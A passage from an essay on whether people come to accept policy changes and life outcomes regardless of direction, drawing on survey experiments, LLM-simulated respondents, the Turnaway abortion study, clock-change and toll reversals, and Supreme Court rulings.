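If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. In the street example the interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4, so the survey shows neither that acceptance differs nor that it is practically equal.

With 3,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the 90% interval would run from about 1.0 to just under 5.0, so acceptance would be equivalent by the agreed standard. The difference would also be statistically significant, because the 95% interval would no longer include zero. Both results can hold because a difference can be real and still be too small to matter.

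Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who saw an interval ending at 6.4 could choose a margin of 7 and conclude that residents accept both streets equally. A wider margin favours the critics over the council, so ideally the two sides would agree on it. They could ask how large a difference in acceptance would lead them to prefer one scheme if everything else were equal.

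### Imagining a policy and living under it

These experiments measure how people respond to being told that a policy is in force, not how they feel after living under it for a year. Granulo and colleagues' before-and-after experiments on resistance to new policies have a similar limitation.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected experiments to understate the status quo effect. A student who is told in a survey that they already hold a job has no habits to break, has no earlier decision to defend, and has not told friends why it was the right choice. Many of their students did not notice which option the question described as the status quo. On this view, people would accept either of two policies, once it was in place, more readily in real life than in a survey.

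A study of drug laws gives this some support. Hamrak and Simonovits, in *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, surveyed 5,053 people about real drugs and invented ones with corresponding properties. For the median legal drug, support for keeping it legal was about 39 points higher than support for legalizing its invented counterpart, a far larger gap than in the ballot experiment. Living with the real drugs for years may have made people more tolerant of them. But people may also enjoy some of these drugs, or have learned things about them that the descriptions left out, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the drugs being legal.

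Survey experiments could also make people seem more willing to accept a policy than they really would be. Respondents do not hear lorries outside a school every morning. If we tell them that a layout is already in place, they may reasonably assume that it works, since the council would presumably have removed it otherwise, whereas residents would find out whether it does. We should expect imagined acceptance to be too high when a policy's drawbacks are hard to picture.

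In Gothenburg, researchers attributed about 12 points of the rise in support to the status quo effect. That figure falls between the 17-point gap in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations and the smaller effects in the ballot experiment. The comparison is rough, because the questions were very different and the Gothenburg figure is uncertain, but it gives no reason to think that experiments greatly understate the effect of a label. Experiments are, however, a poor guide to how people would respond to good or bad consequences they have yet to discover.

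### Asking a language model about a change nobody made

Researchers have also begun to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. We could estimate how residents would have received a southbound street by giving a model a set of profiles that matches the town's population in age, occupation, politics and driving habits. For each profile, we would describe the street a year after the council made it southbound and ask the same survey question that real residents answered about the northbound street. We would then repeat this for the northbound street with the same profiles and compare the model's answers with those of the real residents.

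The estimate depends on how we describe the imaginary year. The simulated parents will probably object if we write that lorries now pass the school, but they may not if we leave that out. A traffic engineer first has to predict whether lorries would pass the school, and the model can then at most help us predict how people would react.

Studies of how well models reproduce human answers have had mixed results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to simulate responses to 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and relative size. The correlation was just as high for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the model's training data. This suggests that a model could help predict the effect of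 a status quo label, which is also an effect of survey wording.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) got less encouraging results in *A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments in psychology and management using large language models*. They repeated 156 experiments with three models and reproduced roughly three-quarters of the main effects, but the simulated effects were usually larger than the human ones. When the original study had found no effect, the models produced a significant one more than two-thirds of the time. This is a serious problem for a symmetry test, because the simulation could show a clear preference for one street when real residents would accept both equally.

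In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues compared real people with simulations based on detailed information about each person. Over 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and those of their simulated twin was only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the human ones. Adding personal detail did little to improve predictions of the average answer. A simulation with too little variation might make a divided town look contented and miss the minority who would never accept the scheme.

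Developers have released better models since these studies, and those may make fewer of these errors. But even a model that predicted every existing poll correctly might be wrong about a policy that no government adopted. Its correct answers may be copied from surveys and news reports in its training data, and there are none about how people responded to a policy that was never adopted. For that policy, its answer may instead be based on the common claim that people get used to change, which is the assumption we wanted to test.

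Existing policies are also an unrepresentative sample, because governments tend to avoid changes they expect people to hate. Suppose people came to accept 90 of the 100 policies in a validation study. A model that always predicted acceptance would be right 90% of the time. It would also predict that people would have accepted every opposite policy, but its 90% score would give us no reason to believe that prediction.

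Removing the names of places and politicians would make it harder for a model to recall the real result, though a distinctive policy might still be recognizable. A better check is to record the model's predictions about changes that governments make after its training ends, including reversals of earlier policies, and compare those predictions with surveys taken a year later. This would still test the model only on reversals that some government was willing to attempt.

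## Policies and lives that went both ways

Occasionally the opposite change happened too, so we don't have to imagine or simulate it. A rule may give two similar groups of people opposite outcomes, or a government may try a policy and later reverse it. These cases are never perfectly matched, but they let us check whether people accept whichever outcome they get.

### Women who had an abortion and women whom clinics turned away

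The best evidence about individuals comes from the Turnaway Study, run by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco. Each American abortion clinic has a limit on how late in pregnancy it will perform an abortion. Between 2008 and 2010, the researchers recruited women at 30 clinics. Some came in the two weeks before the limit and had an abortion. Others came up to three weeks after it, and the clinic turned them away. The researchers phoned both groups about a week later and then every six months for five years. They also followed women who had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy, to check whether abortions near the limit were unusual.

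Every woman in the study had wanted an abortion, so the comparison is much fairer than one between women who have abortions and women who plan to have children. But the groups still differed. *Risk of violence from the man involved in the pregnancy* (Roberts, Biggs and colleagues, 2014) reports that 40% of the women who gave birth after a clinic turned them away had a job at the start, compared with 55% of those who had an abortion near the limit. The women who gave birth were also about a year and a half younger on average and less likely to have children already. In a later commentary, *The Turnaway Study*, the researchers reply that credit reports show the two groups had been in similar financial positions for three years beforehand.

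Another difference arose after the clinics turned women away. *Attitudes Toward Abortion After Receiving vs. Being Denied an Abortion* (Woodruff, Biggs and colleagues, 2018) analysed 191 of these women, of whom 39 had an abortion elsewhere, six miscarried and 146 gave birth. Those who gave birth may therefore include a higher proportion of women who were unsure about having an abortion, which would make their later acceptance look more impressive than it is.

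*Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari and colleagues, 2020) reports on 667 women who had abortions, either early in pregnancy or near the gestational limit. The researchers asked each woman whether, given the situation, the decision had been right for her. At each round of interviews, about 95% said yes. Using a statistical model that allows for missed interviews, the researchers estimated the share at 97.5% after a week and 99.0% after five years.

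Women who had given birth had no abortion to judge, so the researchers asked whether they still wished they could have had one. Snyder (2024), who runs the anti-abortion organisation Secular Pro-Life, quotes the results from the research team's 2021 paper. The share who said yes or didn't know fell from 65% a week after the clinic turned them away to 4% after five years.

At least 95% of one group stood by the abortion, and 96% of the other no longer wished they had had one. These figures are weaker evidence of two-way acceptance than they appear, because the two questions measure different attitudes. The first measures something close to endorsement, while the second measures only which outcome a woman now prefers. Like Harman's young mother, a woman in the second group may answer no because she loves her child and still think the clinic should have helped her.

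The timing of interviews also matters. According to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, 90% of women who had an abortion near the gestational limit felt relief a week later, compared with 49% of those whom clinics had turned away. A researcher who stopped after that first interview would have concluded that women accept having an abortion far more readily than being denied one.

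Critics have questioned the figures for women who had abortions. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* argues that a yes-or-no question cannot show how satisfied a woman is. It also says that the Turnaway researchers elsewhere reported regret in at least 41% of the same sample. But the 41% figure comes from the first week, and people can regret something they would do again. After five years, average regret was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

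Missing answers are a bigger worry. Only 37.5% of the eligible women approached agreed to take part, and about 28% of those in Rocca and colleagues' analysis gave no interview in the last two years. If all the women who dropped out had come to think their abortion was wrong, the share who stood by it would fall from 95% to about 68%. There is no sign this happened, since women who dropped out felt much the same at the start as those who stayed.

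### Accepting the outcome without endorsing the rule

Woodruff and colleagues asked both groups, in the same words, whether women should have a legal right to abortion, a right only in special situations such as rape or incest, or no right at all. After six months, 62% of the women who had given birth supported a general right, compared with 78% of those who had had a near-limit abortion. After four and a half years, the shares were 77% and 88%.

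By then, nearly all the women who had given birth no longer wished they had had an abortion, yet more than three-quarters thought women should have a legal right to one. Most had accepted what happened to them but did not support making it happen to others. Some may still have favoured a time limit, since the question did not mention one. One woman told the researchers that she was mainly against late abortions.

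The experience seems to have affected their views. Six months later, 33% of the women who had had a near-limit abortion said they had become more supportive of abortion rights, and 6% said they had become less supportive. Among those who had given birth, 9% said they had become more supportive and 21% less supportive. In each group, more women reported moving towards the view that fitted their outcome than away from it, as we would expect from rationalization. But these figures rely on the women's recollections, because nobody had asked for their views before they became pregnant.

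Part of the remaining gap may come from which of the women turned away by a clinic went on to give birth. Those who instead miscarried or had an abortion elsewhere were more likely to support abortion rights in later years than even the near-limit group. If the strongest supporters were also the most determined to find another clinic, fewer of them would have given birth, which would have lowered support among the women who did.

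### Similar attitudes, different results

The two groups' lives differed more than their attitudes did. In *Socioeconomic Outcomes of Women Who Receive and Women Who Are Denied*, Foster and colleagues (2018) estimated that women who had given birth had 3.77 times the odds of being in poverty after six months. They were also less likely to work full-time and more likely to receive public assistance, and these differences lasted for four years.

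Diana Greene Foster, the demographer who leads the study, told NBC Philadelphia that 61% of the women whom clinics had turned away were below the poverty line at six months, compared with 45% of those who had had an abortion. The odds ratio of 3.77 therefore does not mean that nearly four times as many of the women turned away were poor. Those women's overdue debts also rose by 78% from before the pregnancy, to an average of about $1,750.

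Snyder points out that by the end of the study the two groups had similar incomes and levels of employment. But most of the women who gave birth had accepted it well before their finances recovered, so the recovery probably doesn't explain why they accepted it.

| Time | Women who still wished for the abortion or didn't know | Finances compared with women who had an abortion |
|---|---|---|
| One week after the clinic turned them away | 65% | Similar until then |
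| First interview after the birth | 12% | More poverty |
| Around the child's first birthday | 7% | More poverty |
| Five years after the clinic turned them away | 4% | Similar incomes and employment |

The evidence on safety is less certain. For two and a half years, Roberts and colleagues asked women about violence from the man involved in the pregnancy. The odds of physical violence fell by about 7% a month among women who had had a near-limit abortion, but by only about 2% a month among those who had given birth, a fall that could easily be chance. Roberts and colleagues suggest that having a child together makes it harder to leave a violent man. But only about 5% of women had reported physical violence from him in the six months before the study, so the estimates rest on few cases, and the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. Psychological violence,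 such as threats, fell in both groups.

Other outcomes were similar. Snyder quotes Foster's book on the study, which found no long-term differences in depression, anxiety or life satisfaction. Most women in both groups also bonded normally with their babies: 91% of those who gave birth after a clinic turned them away, and 97% of those who had an abortion and later had a child. Someone could judge the two outcomes equal by life satisfaction, but not by poverty in the first few years.

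We can estimate the false acceptance rate without settling which outcome was better. Suppose one of the two outcomes was worse for each woman. If giving birth was worse for at least half of the women, then at least half of those who gave birth got their worse outcome. If it was worse for fewer than half, then more than half of those who had an abortion got their worse outcome. Either way, at least half of one group got their worse outcome, but no more than about 5% of either group rejected what had happened. So at least 90% of the women in that group who got their worse outcome accepted it.

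This calculation assumes that the two groups are alike and their questions equivalent, so 90% is a rough figure. Still, it is high enough to undermine a popular argument on each side of the abortion debate. Supporters of abortion rights cite the 99% who think their abortion was right, and Snyder cites the 96% who no longer wish they had had one. Neither figure is strong evidence of which outcome is better for women, because women say similar things after either outcome. Rocca and colleagues use the 99% as evidence against the claim that most women come to regret their abortions, and it does count against that claim.

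### Letting a coin decide

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) found a less symmetrical pattern among people who were stuck on a decision. They tossed a virtual coin that came up either for making a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, or for leaving things as they were. For important decisions, people whose toss came up for change were more likely to make one. Six months later, they were happier and more satisfied with their decision than people whose toss came up for no change.

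The coin toss makes the two groups somewhat more comparable than clinic limits can. NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), a summary by the American economics institute that published an early version of the study, reports that people who made a change were "substantially happier" than those who did not. That comparison alone would prove little, because people who quit their jobs may have had better offers waiting. Comparing people by the instruction the coin gave them avoids this problem, because their job offers could not affect the toss.

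Comparing people by their coin result also dilutes the effect, because many ignored the coin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the people whose coin came up for change made the change, compared with 40% of the others, and that the whole first group was on average 0.4 points happier on a ten-point scale. The coin then changed the decisions of only 20% of people. If it affected happiness only through those decisions, those people gained an average of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 points.

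Levitt's result counts against the idea that people are equally content with whatever they end up doing, and against the status quo effect, which should have favoured those who stayed put. However, most people in both groups could have been satisfied even though the averages differed. Levitt's volunteers were also unusual in being so undecided that they would consult a coin. Many of them may have wanted to change and needed only a push, in which case we should not expect the same result among people who were happy where they were.

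The contrast with the Turnaway Study makes sense given why people become attached to an outcome. A woman who gives birth has a child she is very likely to love, while someone who stays in a dull job has the same reasons to leave as before. Staying in a job is also easier to undo than giving birth. An employee who stayed because of the coin feels less pressure to accept that outcome because they can still resign next month.

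### Clock changes and a paused toll

Countries have also tried a policy and then its reverse. During the oil crisis of 1973, Congress put the United States on year-round daylight saving time to save energy, starting in January 1974. According to polls reported in the *New York Times* at the time, 79% of Americans approved in December 1973, but only 42% did in February, after several weeks of dark mornings. Parents were particularly worried about children travelling to school before sunrise. Congress restored standard time for the following winter.

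Support fell after the change, whereas support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose once drivers were paying it. The February poll was taken when conditions were worst for the policy, since the extra hour of evening light is more welcome in spring. Congress had also introduced the policy as a temporary measure, and people seem less inclined to rationalize a rule that may soon end. Even so, support should not have fallen by 37 points in two months if people got used to almost anything.

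In 2011 Russia stopped changing its clocks and stayed on summer time all year. After complaints about dark winter mornings, it moved to permanent winter time in 2014. Several regions then decided that it got dark too early and moved their clocks forward again. In the Volgograd region, voters chose in 2018 to move an hour ahead of Moscow, and in 2020 they voted to go back.

Volgograd has tried both options, and is probably the closest we will get to a town that has run its one-way street in each direction. Its voters turned against each time zone while living under it. As with the one-way street, rejecting both options does little to show which is better, but it does show that people don't always come to accept whichever one they are given. The people who voted in 2020 were not exactly those who had voted in 2018, though, and some may have objected mainly to being on a different time from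 Moscow.

At first glance, New Yorkers appear to have accepted both the pause of the congestion toll and its later introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul paused the toll in June 2024, a few weeks before it was due to start, and a Siena College poll that month found that voters across the state approved by about two to one. She then revived the toll at a lower price, and it began in January 2025. By the spring, opposition across the state had shrunk, and voters in the city leaned towards keeping it.

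The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* predicted this kind of shift when the toll was still due to start in 2021. Drawing on Laurin's studies of rationalization, it suggested that drivers would view the toll more kindly once it was in force, however it affected their journeys. The prediction seems to have been right, but traffic also sped up, which could explain the shift too.

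The two decisions are also a poor match. The pause kept the roads free, so voters who approved of it had nothing new to get used to, and they were polled too soon to have adjusted anyway. The toll they later accepted was $9 at peak times, while the one Hochul paused was $15. Statewide polls also include suburban commuters, whom city polls leave out. For a fair test, we would need to know how New Yorkers would have felt in 2026 if Hochul had never lifted the pause.

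### Opposite rulings from the same court

The US Supreme Court has also ruled both ways on abortion. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) it found a constitutional right to abortion, and in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) it overturned *Roe* and left the matter to the states. If Americans came to accept whatever the Court decided, support for legal abortion should have risen after the first ruling and fallen after the second.

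Accounts differ on whether support for abortion rights rose after *Roe*. The Association for Psychological Science states that it increased over the next year. But Ura (2014), in *Backlash and Legitimation*, cites a study by Franklin and Kosaki that found no overall increase between the year before the ruling and the year of it. Opinion split further along religious lines, as Protestants became more favourable on average and Catholics less. A level average can therefore hide acceptance in one group and growing opposition in another.

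Decades of living with *Roe* did not change overall public opinion on abortion much either. Woodruff and colleagues cite Gallup polls from 1975, 1985 and 2005. In each, about 20% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all circumstances, about 55% in some, and about 20% in none.

After *Dobbs*, public opinion moved slightly away from the Court's position. The Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans in 2021 wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, and 63% did in 2024. The two rulings came nearly fifty years apart, and their effects were not exact opposites, because *Roe* overrode state bans across the country while *Dobbs* let each state choose. Still, neither ruling persuaded the country as a whole, so this case shows no sign that people came to accept changes in both directions.

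Two rulings on gay rights are closer opposites. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Court allowed states to treat gay sex as a crime, and in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) it overruled that decision. Ura cites a study that found support for the Court's position rose in the year of *Bowers* and fell in the year of *Lawrence*, so opinion moved against gay rights both times. Americans accepted *Bowers* more readily than *Lawrence*, at least at first, but few people would now treat that as evidence that *Bowers* was right.

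In the 1980s, as the Supreme Court let states regulate abortion more strictly, growing numbers of Americans told pollsters they supported abortion policy "as it is now". This shift is hard to interpret, because they may have come to accept the stricter rules or may have wanted them all along.

### Backlash first, agreement later

Ura looked at the Court's major decisions from 1956 to 2009 together, because individual rulings can have unusual features. The thermostatic theory predicts that the public will react against the Court. When policy becomes more liberal, people feel less need for further liberal policy, much as a thermostat turns the heating off in a warm room. A rival theory predicts that the Court's prestige will draw people towards its rulings.

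Ura measured opinion with an index of public mood, which combines dozens of regular poll questions to estimate how liberal Americans want policy to be. To measure the Court's direction, Ura kept a running total of liberal minus conservative rulings, compared with the average year, using only decisions that made the front page of the *New York Times*. Ura also accounted for major laws, inflation and unemployment.

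Both theories turned out to be partly right. A liberal ruling made the public mood 0.09 points more conservative in the same year, but in the long run made it 0.09 points more liberal. Each year, about 28% of the remaining distance to the long-run effect disappeared. After *k* years, the effect of one liberal ruling is therefore

0.09 − 0.18 × 0.72<sup>k</sup>.

| Years after a liberal ruling | Effect on public mood (positive means more liberal) |
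|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.06 |
| 10 | +0.08 |

In a typical year, the running total shifts by about five rulings, so mood eventually changes by about half a point. Ura found no significant effect for rulings that did not make the front page.

Ura's model cannot show that the public eventually comes round to liberal and conservative rulings alike, because it assumes that the two have equal and opposite effects. It uses a single running total, in which a conservative ruling cancels out a liberal one. If Americans had come round only to liberal rulings, the model would have averaged this with their response to conservative ones. Ura lists whether the two responses are symmetrical as an open question. Separate running totals for liberal and conservative rulings would help to answer it, though they would make each estimate less precise.

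Public mood is also an uncertain guide to acceptance. Ura estimates that a major liberal law from Congress makes the mood 0.26 points more conservative in the long run, with no later recovery. This shift might mean that people reject such laws, but it could also mean that they have accepted them and don't want to go further. People who are satisfied with a new health programme, for example, may stop asking for more.

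Polls on the specific subjects of rulings avoid this ambiguity. In two studies that Ura describes, Thomas Marshall compared polls taken before and after 46 decisions and found that opinion moved away from the Court as often as towards it. In the earlier study, which covered 18 decisions, the shift depended on how much time had passed. Marshall's estimates imply that opinion first moved 7.4 percentage points away from the Court and then recovered by 2.2 points a year, so it would return to its starting level after about 3.4 years (7.4 / 2.2). This fits Ura's pattern fairly well, but the estimates come from 18 pairs of polls on different subjects rather than from polls that tracked opinion on the same ruling year by year.

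### When change keeps running the same way

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that many societies have moved towards liberal values over a long period. By liberal values he means, roughly, respect for individuals as moral equals and opposition to needless violence and coercion. Examples of the trend include the abolition of slavery and the spread of votes for women. If people accepted any change equally readily, we might instead expect values to wander over the centuries in no particular direction.

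Huemer uses this trend to defend moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He is answering sceptics who say that our moral beliefs come from genes and culture, which have no tendency to track such truths. He thinks the sceptics cannot explain why values have moved so consistently in one direction. The best explanation, he argues, is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually come to see this.

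The argument does count against the view that major moral changes are equally likely to be liberal or illiberal, and that people accept them either way. If this view is right and a society makes ten such changes, the chance that all ten will be liberal is 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%. So if we see ten liberal changes in a row, we should doubt that they came about this way.

But this shows only that the process had a direction, which need not have come from people's judgment. Suppose people accept every change blindly, but 90% of the changes put in force are liberal. All ten will then be liberal about 35% of the time. Rising wealth might produce this imbalance, if people who feel secure have less use for harsh punishments and strict obedience. Power might also produce it, if liberal countries win wars and write the peace terms.

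Imitation also makes the trend weaker evidence. If fifty countries each abolished slavery after thinking it through separately, that would be fifty pieces of evidence, but there would be far fewer if most of them copied a few influential neighbours or gave in to the British navy. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, agrees that there seems to have been a global shift towards liberal values, but argues that the historical record fits better with there being no moral truths of Huemer's kind.

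Some of these explanations are compatible with Huemer's. Wealth may have helped people judge better by paying for schools and newspapers through which they learned what slavery was like for enslaved people. To separate insight from drift, we could compare laws that extend rights with laws that take them away. If people can recognize moral improvements, laws that take rights away should be harder to sustain, given similar amounts of force.

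Some historical cases don't fit that prediction easily. In 1776, New Jersey began allowing women who owned enough property to vote. It took the vote away from them in 1807, and they did not get it back until 1920. The ban lasted more than three times as long as the right had, which looks like acceptance, but the people with the most reason to object could no longer do so at the polls.
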